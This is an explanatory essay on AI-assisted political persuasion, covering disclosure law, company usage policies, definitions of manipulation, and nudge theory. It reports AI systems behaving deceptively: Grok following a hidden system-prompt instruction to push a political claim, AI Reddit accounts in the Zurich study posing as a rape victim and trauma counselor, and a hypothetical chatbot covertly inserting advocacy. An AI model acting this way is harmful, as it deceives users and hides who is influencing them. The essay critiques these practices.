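State laws generally require committees that campaign for or against a ballot measure to report their donors. But if a developer gives money to a nonprofit that then gives it to the committee, the report may show only the nonprofit. Arizona voters addressed this in 2022 with a law that makes large campaign spenders trace money back to its original source and name the bigger donors. It applies to ballot measures as well as candidates.

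Advertising law leaves a similar gap for influencers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects anyone paid to endorse a product to disclose the payment. But its authority over deceptive practices is limited to commerce, and it hasn't used its endorsement rules against purely political posts. An influencer paid to praise data centers therefore generally doesn't have to tell followers about the payment. Some states have stricter rules. Since 2024, California has required people paid by a campaign committee to disclose it when they post about a candidate or ballot measure, although its regulator can only ask a court to order compliance. Texas has a similar rule.

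Advertising law may apply to what a company says about its own business. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court ruled that Nike's press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, so a customer could sue Nike for false advertising. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. By the same reasoning, a developer might be liable in California for a false promise about its own water use. A residents' association that made a false claim about that water use would probably not be liable, since it has nothing to sell.

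### State rules on AI in campaigns

States have written most of the American rules on AI in campaigns. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people or events) or require campaigns to disclose AI. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which quotes a *Washington Post* investigation, puts the number above 30. The *Post* adds that states often lack the resources to enforce these laws and that opponents have challenged some as unconstitutional. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes.

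California still requires a disclaimer on campaign ads with AI-generated images, audio or video. In Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, the state's campaign regulator, Adam Silver, defended the rule but admitted that it affects speech. He cited research by the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that a disclaimer changed how some voters interpreted an ad. Greenwood said the same study found that trust fell even when the rest of the ad was identical. A campaign that wants people to trust its ad therefore has a reason to omit the disclaimer, even if everything in the ad is true.

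Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. Some of these videos may have been legal, since some states don't require disclosure and others require it only for deceptive content.

Two other rules apply to AI that talks to voters. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under robocall law, so campaigns generally need consent before using them to call mobile phones. California forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. That law covers large websites and apps but appears to leave out text messages, which Convos and similar companies use to reach voters.

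The county campaign could comply with nearly all of these rules without changing its methods. State deepfake laws don't cover a written leaflet or stop a campaign from testing 20 versions of it and choosing recipients by their fears. General privacy laws in US states also offer little protection, because they often exempt nonprofits and most, unlike EU law, don't list political opinions as sensitive data.

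### Companies that campaigned through their own apps

A company with millions of users can reach them without buying ads. In 2020 Uber and other gig companies spent over $200 million promoting California's Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as independent contractors. Uber also campaigned through its app. It warned riders that fares and waiting times would rise if the measure failed, and it sent drivers messages that they could dismiss by tapping either "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK." A group of drivers sued under a state law against coercing employees' political activity, but a judge refused to block the messages. The measure passed with about 59% of the vote. Nobody can tell how many of those votes the app messages won, because so much conventional advertising ran at the same time.

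TikTok's attempt to rally its users against a bill failed. On March 7, 2024, a House committee was considering legislation to force the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a US ban. TikTok warned users that Congress was planning a "total ban," asked for their zip codes, and offered a button to call their representative. Calls flooded congressional offices, many from teenagers. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and some supporters said the calls had proved their point about the app's power. The bill became law in April. When the app briefly went offline in January 2025, TikTok praised President-elect Donald Trump in a message to users for offering to help.

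In India, Facebook campaigned for Free Basics, which gave people free access to a limited set of websites that Facebook had approved. Critics said it would let Facebook choose what poor people could see online. When the telecom regulator asked for comments on this sort of pricing in December 2015, Facebook prompted its users to send the regulator a prewritten email of support, and more than a million did. But the email didn't answer the regulator's specific questions, and the regulator accused Facebook of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll." The regulator banned the pricing in February 2016, and Facebook withdrew the service from India.

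Opponents of Free Basics had also sent the regulator over a million prewritten emails earlier in 2015. But they had to recruit their supporters, while Facebook could put its request in front of people who had opened the site to see their friends. The same objection applies to the January 2012 campaign against two US copyright bills, which many of Facebook's critics liked. Google put a black bar over its logo and asked users to sign a petition, and Wikipedia shut its English site for a day. Congress dropped the bills. Anyone who thinks that campaign was fine but TikTok's alert was an abuse needs a reason other than the policy at stake. One possible reason, in Wikipedia's case, is that it is a nonprofit whose volunteer editors voted for the blackout.

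In all of these messages, users could see who was speaking and what the company wanted, which makes the method easier to defend but also easier to resist. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash. The TikTok and Free Basics campaigns fit that conclusion well, though they sought to influence officials rather than a public vote.

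### Grok and the hidden instruction

Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 were different because users hadn't been told that anyone was trying to influence them. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. xAI said the change, made early on May 14, directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and violated company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes to them more strictly, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

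Many people were suspicious of this explanation because Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, had been making similar claims about the country. xAI never publicly named the person responsible. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had also said that an employee added it without approval.

Whether or not Musk was involved, the incident showed that one person with access could change what a chatbot told a great many people within hours. The new instruction might have lasted much longer if it had affected only answers about South Africa and not unrelated conversations.

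### Why chatbot makers have a conflict of interest

A county resident who asks ChatGPT whether data centers raise electric bills gets the answer from a company that wants to build them. OpenAI (2026) lists AI infrastructure and energy among its public policy priorities. This is much like asking a real estate agent whether now is a good time to buy, except that the resident may not know that OpenAI has a position on data centers.

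Companies that favor regulation have the same problem. Anthropic, which helps fund the Public First network, may sincerely believe in stronger safeguards, but strict rules could also suit a company that already follows similar ones. A user who asks Claude whether a safety bill is a good idea has as much reason to question the answer. ArcaMax reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public, which would likely raise these stakes.

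A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, and nobody has published evidence that ChatGPT or Claude slants its answers on data centers to suit its maker. But a model could become biased without anyone ordering it, for example if the employees who judge its answers during training share the company's view of AI. Users would find this hard to detect because they see only their own conversations.

OpenAI also decides which other campaigners can use its tools. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes users who OpenAI believed worked for a Chinese government contractor. They had ChatGPT make comic strips about the power grid and electricity prices. Accounts on X that appeared to be fake then posted the comics beside links to real news stories. OpenAI said the campaign got little attention online and that the debate over data centers already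 existed. Exposing a hidden foreign campaign is useful, but this one attacked something OpenAI wants to build. The public depends on the company to look just as hard for fake accounts that support data centers.

### What the companies forbid their customers

OpenAI has some of the strictest rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban manipulation and deception, political campaigning, lobbying, and classifying individuals by their personal traits. They also ban inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The county's vote on a moratorium is a ballot measure, so the rules cover most of the campaign.

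| Step in the county campaign | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| Summarize the 50,000 comments by topic | Allowed |
| Label named residents as fearful or angry | Probably banned as profiling |
| Brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver | Allowed |
| Write 20 leaflets for mass distribution | Banned |
| Choose which residents get which leaflet | Banned, even if a person reviews the messages |
| Run a chatbot that texts voters | Banned |
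| Urge the county board to act when no vote is due | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because OpenAI bans lobbying without defining it in either document. Much of the campaigning over AI concerns bills, permits and chip exports, which the public doesn't vote on, so OpenAI is free to decide whether its lobbying ban covers that campaigning.

Paid messages inside ChatGPT face a broader ban. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) currently exclude ads for or against any public policy and all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements such as a county's notice of where to vote.

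Other companies allow more. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower ban on deceptive uses and voter targeting. Under that version, the county campaign could use Claude to write 20 truthful leaflets but not to decide who gets each one. Google's generative AI policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes but not campaigning itself. In the US, Google also limits the targeting of election ads to age, gender and location. Meta has kept political advertisers from using its AI ad-making tools since 2023. However, the license for its downloadable Llama models prohibits deception but not campaigning, and Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. xAI's 2025 policy had general rules against harm and deception but no specific ban on campaigning.

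A campaign that OpenAI turns away can go to a competitor or run an open model. OpenAI's ban may make AI campaigning less convenient but can't prevent it.

### Campaigns use ChatGPT anyway

The *Post* found that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle. Two stated in their filings that they used it for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. About 30 political action committees and parties also paid OpenAI, and the Republican National Committee paid the most, roughly $9,700. Payment alone doesn't prove a violation, since OpenAI allows internal work. Consultants told the *Post* that the filings understate how widely campaigns use AI to write for voters.

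The *Post* also tested ChatGPT. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, but in early September it refused the same request. When asked for an email soliciting donations to a particular candidate, it wrote one, then refused the request later the same day. In a similar test under an earlier version of the rules, the Mozilla Foundation got personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

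Because enforcement is inconsistent, a consultant who keeps asking for help with leaflets might get it, while a volunteer who obeys the rules will not. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, complained to the *Post* that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write the social media post that promotes it. OpenAI would probably answer that the post is what reaches voters in bulk. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the ban as something to keep in place while society works out norms for AI in politics.

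### Do the rules bind the companies themselves?

OpenAI's usage policies govern customers' use of its services. They let OpenAI approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, case by case, and OpenAI gives national security work as an example. It has not announced an exception for political persuasion, but the policies don't rule one out for, say, a government that wants to promote data centers.

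OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is the document that comes closest to binding it. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Under the 2025 version, only OpenAI can issue system-level instructions, which users can't override and may not know exist (OpenAI, 2025). Someone used the same kind of access to change Grok. The Spec also has "red-line principles," which include not allowing OpenAI's models to be used for manipulation at scale or for eroding participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with the previous version and found these principles unchanged. The revision also made human agency one of five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose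 and act for themselves.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A hidden system message telling ChatGPT to play down the effect of data centers when answering the resident's question about electric bills would break that promise. Training the model to do the same would not involve a system message, but it would contradict the Spec's default of objectivity. OpenAI's election page also describes ChatGPT as designed not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction.

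Anthropic addresses its own interests more explicitly. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to give those interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, apart from considering harm that Claude's conduct might do to the company. That is the right instruction for a chatbot whose maker funds one side of a policy debate, but Anthropic wrote it, trains Claude to follow it and can change it.

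These promises also depend on whether training works. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following the Spec, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better.

The promises cover a chatbot's answers much better than the rest of the product. Suppose Congress were about to vote on a bill that OpenAI opposed, and ChatGPT showed every user a banner with a button for calling their representative. The objectivity promise wouldn't clearly apply, because the banner wouldn't be an answer from the model. The ad policies might apply, though OpenAI wrote them for outside advertisers. US law would probably protect the banner as the company's own political speech, just as it let Uber and TikTok send their messages.

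The law might do more to limit secret steering. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives consumers about its product, as the FTC did when Facebook broke its privacy promises. If OpenAI promised objective answers and secretly slanted them, a regulator could call that deceptive. The company might reply that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. Courts haven't settled this, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. A regulator would also have to prove that the answers were slanted, and a company that hadn't promised objectivity would be harder to sue.

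## When does persuasion become manipulation?

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, and OpenAI forbids its customers to manipulate people, but it is hard to tell from either rule which messages count as manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no real choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and playing on a fear. Philosophers disagree about what the ten have in common. Four of their answers are especially useful for judging AI-optimized persuasion, though each fits some cases poorly.

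### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert, in this sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure." Facebook denied offering such targeting. If it did offer it, a teenager who saw one of these ads would have had no way to know why it appeared at that moment.

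Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can also manipulate others openly. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's own example, an expert in online marketing starts seeing baby ads as she approaches 30. She recognizes the technique and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

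The personality-matched political ads that still worked after a pop-up warning are a similar case. If manipulation has to be hidden, an ad with a good enough warning is not manipulative, even when it still works. Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. Governments might then prefer to teach the public to spot tricks, because that is politically easier than stopping the people who use them.

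### Faulty feelings and skipped reflection

In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Noggle went by what the influencer considers faulty, so the father in Barnhill's example is not manipulating his daughter if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. A campaigner who wrongly but sincerely believes that a data center will dry up the county's wells is not manipulating anyone by saying so. Other philosophers go by whether the belief or feeling really is faulty, and by that test both are manipulators despite their good faith.

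Nagging is a harder case for Noggle. A teenager who pesters a parent for a phone needn't create any false belief or misplaced feeling. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to solve this by treating manipulation as causing mistakes, including acting against one's better judgment. A parent who knows better but gives in makes that kind of mistake. Cohen (2025) questions whether pressure works this way, and a parent might reasonably decide that peace at home is worth a phone.

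The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses a different test. In his 2016 definition, which Klenk quotes, influence is manipulative insofar as it does too little to make people reflect and deliberate. But many harmless influences don't make people reflect either. A job applicant wears a suit to make a good impression, and graphic pictures of smoking's effects may tell smokers nothing new, yet few people would call either manipulative.

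Sunstein's 2025 book, also called *Manipulation*, begins with Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions. The users could not reflect on the change to their news feeds because nobody had told them about it. According to the Stanford entry, Sunstein now doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. The book proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, which would need only a rough definition.

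### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, people manipulate if they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose their method without regard to whether it shows that person any reasons for it. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switched to "indifference," because manipulators often plan carefully.

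This definition fits message testing uncomfortably well. The county campaign's survey measures how far a message moves opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, but not whether a good reason or an ominous photograph moved it. A campaign that always sends the top-scoring message is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if nobody on its staff wants to mislead anyone. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers," so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one.

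Automated testing is a problem for definitions of manipulation that require an intention to lead people astray. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries many designs and keeps whichever wins the most votes for a candidate. The algorithm has no such intention, and its designers may not have one either. Under Klenk's definition, the designers can still be at fault for not caring how their system gets its results.

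The definition's weakness is its breadth. A parent who sings to get a toddler into a car seat isn't trying to reveal reasons, and neither is the applicant in the suit. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral description, so he accepts that the word covers careless influence on young children while suspecting that such influence is often fine. Calling a campaign manipulative in this sense therefore doesn't show that it did anything wrong.

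### When fear fits the facts

Fear can be the right response to a real danger, so an emotional appeal isn't inherently manipulative. Campaigners who want to use fear should ask whether the facts justify it, and whether they would have used it even if the facts didn't.

Suppose the best estimate is that new data centers would add $6 a month to a typical household's electric bill. The moratorium campaign tells the true story of a retired couple elsewhere whose bill rose by $90. Readers who now dread a $90 increase are more afraid than the estimate warrants, even though they have been told nothing false. Printing the $6 estimate beside the story would help.

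The fear also has to be relevant to the decision. If the developer would build in the next county instead, and the same utility would spread the cost over both counties, bills would rise whether or not the moratorium passed. Residents would be right to worry about their bills, but that worry wouldn't be a reason to vote for the moratorium.

The same questions apply to the developer. Its ad might feature an electrician who drives two hours each way to find work. If the site would need hundreds of electricians for two years and very few after that, the ad should make this clear.

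If a campaign would have told the couple's story even with an estimate of 50 cents, because that story scored highest, any match between the fear and the facts is luck. The political theorist Keith Dowding suggests a stricter rule, that persuaders shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A consultant who would be willing to write the opposite appeal for the other side would probably break this rule.

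The two questions can have different answers. An activist who sincerely overstates a danger stirs up fear that doesn't fit the facts, but cares about getting them right. A cynical consultant might run an accurate warning without caring whether it is accurate.

### Four versions of the county campaign

The table applies the four definitions to versions of the county campaign that differ in what residents see, such as the couple's story or the electrician's, and in who sees it. In the last version, a resident asks a chatbot for help with a household budget, and the chatbot follows a hidden instruction to add two sentences about data centers.

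| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty beliefs or feelings (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual leaflet for everyone | No | No, unless the choice of facts misleads | No | Only if the campaign cared about nothing but its score |
| Vivid, true story for everyone | No | Only if the story is untypical | Slightly | Only if the campaign cared about nothing but its score |
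| Same story, only for people flagged as anxious | Yes | More likely than for everyone | Probably | Very probably |
| Chatbot raises the topic unasked | Yes | Probably | Depends on what it writes | Probably |

Most of the definitions count the leaflet as acceptable. Klenk's is the exception. Under it, the same leaflet could be manipulative when one campaign sends it and not when another does, so reading the leaflet isn't enough to tell whether it is manipulative.

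They differ more on the vivid story. Susser and colleagues would not object to it, because nothing about it is hidden. On Noggle's view, whether it is manipulative depends on how typical the story is.

Showing the story only to people flagged as anxious fares badly under all four. Residents can see the story and its sponsor, but they can't see that software picked them because of a letter they wrote to the county. A line explaining this would remove the secrecy but wouldn't answer the other objections. If fear of higher bills is justified, the people who most need the story are those who aren't worried yet. Targeting people who are already anxious makes sense only if the campaign wants people who are easy to persuade.

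A campaign that sent the story to homes with electric heating would also use personal data, but it would choose people with a stronger reason to care. Many of the people a classifier flags as anxious won't be. That makes the method less effective, but it doesn't excuse the attempt.

The definitions also disagree about the chatbot, but in a different way. Its two sentences might give an accurate and relevant reason that the resident could weigh as carefully as anything in a leaflet, so the chatbot might pass Sunstein's test. But the resident probably believes that the sentences are there to help with the budget. That false belief makes the resident less likely to ask who benefits from the advice. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of such remarks barely changed opinion, which is reassuring about their consequences, but the remarks are still dishonest.

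### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview who didn't know they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, which has nearly 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta."

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the researchers gave language models only the post. For personalized ones, another model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the models wrote 16 candidates, an AI judge picked one through a knockout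 tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Personalizing replies by guessing who people were therefore added very little. The advantage over humans is approximate, because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that stayed on the site. People also award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether their change of mind lasted.

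The accounts also lied about who was behind them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed an identity for itself in 43% and appealed to personal experience, which it could not have had, in 65%. Only about 20% encouraged readers to judge by their feelings.

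Inventing the rape victim was manipulation under nearly any definition, since readers gave the argument weight because they thought it came from someone who had lived through an assault. Generic replies without a false identity are a harder case, because the people who read them had asked for counterarguments and got them, and only the source was hidden.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes the researchers' defense that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they don't suspect persuasion. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and said they had checked each comment for harm.

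The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on April 26, 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would send formal legal demands. The university warned the lead researcher and announced stricter reviews, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, felt violated but thought the researchers had meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

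In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says research without consent can be acceptable if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must also tell people afterward and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, much as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. The fake trauma counselor probably made the Reddit study too risky, though Hurst admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

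The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that there was another way to study covert persuasion. Participants were told before they agreed to take part that they might encounter persuasive information, but the chatbot didn't announce when it was trying to persuade them. The warning may have put some of them on guard, which was the Zurich team's worry. A political campaign that copied the Reddit method would have a much weaker excuse than the researchers, since it would be trying to win rather than to learn something that benefits the public.

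### The objection that all politics does this

A campaign consultant might reply that politicians have always told moving stories, dressed for the part and changed their pitch from one voter to the next. Cohen partly supports this, arguing that everyone manipulates and that manipulation is often but not inherently wrong. Under a definition as broad as Klenk's, nearly every campaign is manipulative, so the label is a weak objection to AI in particular.

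The Stanford entry answers part of this with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Some emotional influence is unavoidable in politics too, but deliberately aiming it at people's weak points still needs a justification.

AI also allows private, tailored persuasion on a much larger scale than older methods did. Television ads were public, and a canvasser tailoring pitches at 50 doors an evening would need 1,000 evenings to reach 50,000 residents. Software can have 50,000 private conversations in a day, and opponents may hear none of them.

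The two sides also know very different things. A resident can watch a canvasser's face and ask awkward questions, but can't see the labels and test scores behind a targeted message. The "anxious" label came from a letter the resident wrote to persuade officials, not to help a campaign find a weak spot.

The consultant could fairly point out that direct-mail firms have bought personal data and sent private appeals for decades. That is a reason to judge some old direct mail more harshly. These replies are not objections to a truthful leaflet or story that everyone can see, even if a language model wrote it.

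Some campaigners may accept that their method is manipulative but say the stakes justify it. Most philosophers allow that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Supporters of regulation might compare the bomb to humans losing control of AI, and supporters of the build-out might compare it to losing the AI race to China.

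But the interrogator knows that the bomb exists and is dealing with the person who planted it. In a policy campaign, the public is trying to decide how serious the danger is and what to do about it, and the residents have done nothing wrong. The exception also requires that no better method is available, and in the basic-income experiment, open argument worked far better than covert persuasion.

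## Can emotional government messaging be justified as a nudge?

Officials who want to steer the public usually compare their methods to nudges. The comparison works for some government messages, but it mostly fails once the government is trying to change what citizens think of its own policy. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers behavior without banning options or changing costs much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and two years later the British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team, known as the "Nudge Unit." If an emotional message about data centers is just another nudge, the invented county has done little wrong.

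### Why Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges

Thaler and Sunstein argue that officials often can't avoid influencing people. A school cafeteria has to put something at the front of the line, and students will take more of whatever is there, so it might as well be fruit. Students can still choose cake. The aim is also to make people better off by their own judgment, not the planner's.

A retirement plan that Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi is a good example. Workers agree in advance to save part of each future pay raise, and they can leave the plan at any time. At the first company to try it, 78% of workers offered the plan joined, and their average saving rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% over 40 months. Many workers say they save too little, so the plan helps them do what they already wanted.

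Thaler and Sunstein add a safeguard called the publicity principle, under which a government should use only methods it would be willing to defend openly to those affected. They took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the basic rules of a society should be ones that everyone could know and accept openly, an idea he credited to Kant. Thaler and Sunstein's practical reason for the principle is that officials who hide a method will be embarrassed when it comes out. They also think a government that uses methods it couldn't defend openly treats its citizens as tools.

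Officials can easily overestimate their willingness to defend a method, so the county could test itself by drafting a line for the leaflet: "We tested 20 messages and sent you this one because our software thinks you are anxious." If officials would delete that line before printing, they aren't willing to defend the method. Even an honest announcement may not be enough. Thaler and Sunstein considered a government that announced it would use subliminal ads, for instance against heavy drinking, and still objected because nobody could see or monitor the ads' influence.

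### What the critics object to

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) accept that something always influences people's choices. They object to "shaping" choices, which means deliberately using flaws in people's decision-making to get them to pick one option. In their view, this reduces people's control over their own deliberation even if every option remains, whereas giving people reasons does not. By this standard, reminders and accurate labels are clearly acceptable, but a frightening photograph that the county chose only because it scored highest is not.

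Luc Bovens (2009) pointed out that many nudges "work best in the dark." Students who learn that the cafeteria put fruit first to improve their diets may choose cake instead. Bovens also noted that a government can be open about a type of nudge without being open about each use of it, and he wanted a watchful person to be able to spot each use. The county could announce once a year that it tests messages, but residents would still not know which leaflets it had tested or why they got one.

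Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen (2013) built on this by distinguishing transparent from non-transparent nudges. A nudge is transparent if the people it affects can reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself. The words "look right" painted on London's streets meet this test, but smaller plates that make diners eat less do not. Hansen and Jespersen also separate nudges that act on habits from nudges that act on deliberate choices, and they are most critical of hidden influence on deliberate choices. Voting on a moratorium is a highly deliberate choice, and a reader can't tell from a leaflet that software picked it for them, even if the county signed it.

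The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to nudging on grounds of dignity. In a 2014 review of Sunstein's work, he wrote that he would rather become a better chooser than have an official take advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own good. Sunstein usually answers that many nudges work like a GPS, which gives people a route and lets them ignore it. That is a fair defense of maps and calorie labels, but a fear appeal doesn't make anyone better at choosing.

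The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) argued that software changes the problem. A cafeteria looks the same to every student, but an online service can adapt to each user, and adapt again after each click, using what it learns from other users. She called this a "hypernudge." Her examples were commercial, such as search results and news feeds, but the *Science* study's chatbot, which chose among its own draft replies, is a hypernudge aimed at political opinion. Bovens's watchful citizen would have no fixed design to spot, because each person gets a different conversation.

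Critics also worry about what happens when people discover secret nudges. *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that discovery can provoke strong reactions, damage trust in the institutions behind the nudges and stigmatize the groups they targeted.

### How much nudges achieve

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Within months, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a range that reached zero. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units on about 23 million people. The published trials raised the targeted behavior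 by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the nudge units' trials.

These averages combine interventions as different as automatic enrollment in a pension, which can have a huge effect, and a reworded letter, which usually has a small one. A county's leaflet looks much more like the letter. None of this research measured support for a policy. Small effects make nudges less alarming, but they also make it harder to justify giving up openness for a gain of a point or so.

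### From what people do to what they think

If the county government opposes the moratorium and calls its best-scoring message a nudge, three of the defenses get weaker, and the one that depends on people's own judgment fails completely.

Workers wanted to save before anyone offered them a plan, and a researcher could have confirmed this by asking them. The county measures its message by how much it changes residents' opinion of data centers, but that same opinion ought to decide whether the message helped them. If the message works, more residents will say afterward that defeating the moratorium was good for them. A successful message for the moratorium would leave residents just as satisfied with the opposite result. Sunstein has acknowledged that this test is hard to apply when a nudge creates the preference that people later use to judge it.

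Officials might answer that messages winning support for data centers serve residents' goals, because residents want jobs. But residents also want quiet, water and low electric bills. The county put the question on the ballot because it isn't supposed to decide for residents whether the jobs are worth the drawbacks.

The defense that a nudge leaves options open holds only formally here. Residents can still vote either way, but a resident who sees through the county's message has to live with the result anyway, whereas a worker who dislikes the savings plan can decline it.

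The argument that influence is unavoidable still applies to anything the county must write, such as the ballot question or the notice about where to vote, because somebody has to choose the words and the order of the facts. The county could even test different versions of these texts and keep the one that most readers understand correctly, instead of the one that wins the most support. But the argument doesn't apply to a campaign, which the county can choose not to run.

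The publicity principle holds up best because it doesn't depend on the government knowing what people want. It rules out covert messages, and probably also the label "anxious." But it doesn't rule out everything objectionable, because officials who are sure that data centers will save the county might willingly defend a misleadingly frightening ad in public.

### Britain's advice to raise the sense of threat

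On March 22, 2020, the day before Britain announced its first Covid lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioral scientists advising the government, finished a short paper, *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020). The advisers wrote that many people still didn't feel threatened. In a suggestion that became notorious, they said officials needed to use "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to raise "the perceived level of personal threat" among the complacent. They added that such messages would work only if they also made clear what people could do to reduce the danger.

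The advisers rated ten options on six criteria, including acceptability, effectiveness and side effects. They gave the threat option the same ratings as appeals to responsibility for others and positive messages about protective actions, except on side effects. They expected those two to have positive side effects but warned that the threat option could have negative ones. Their ratings gave the threat option no advantage over either, although they thought that several approaches together would work best. They also noted that they had written the paper quickly and that much of the evidence had not been peer reviewed.

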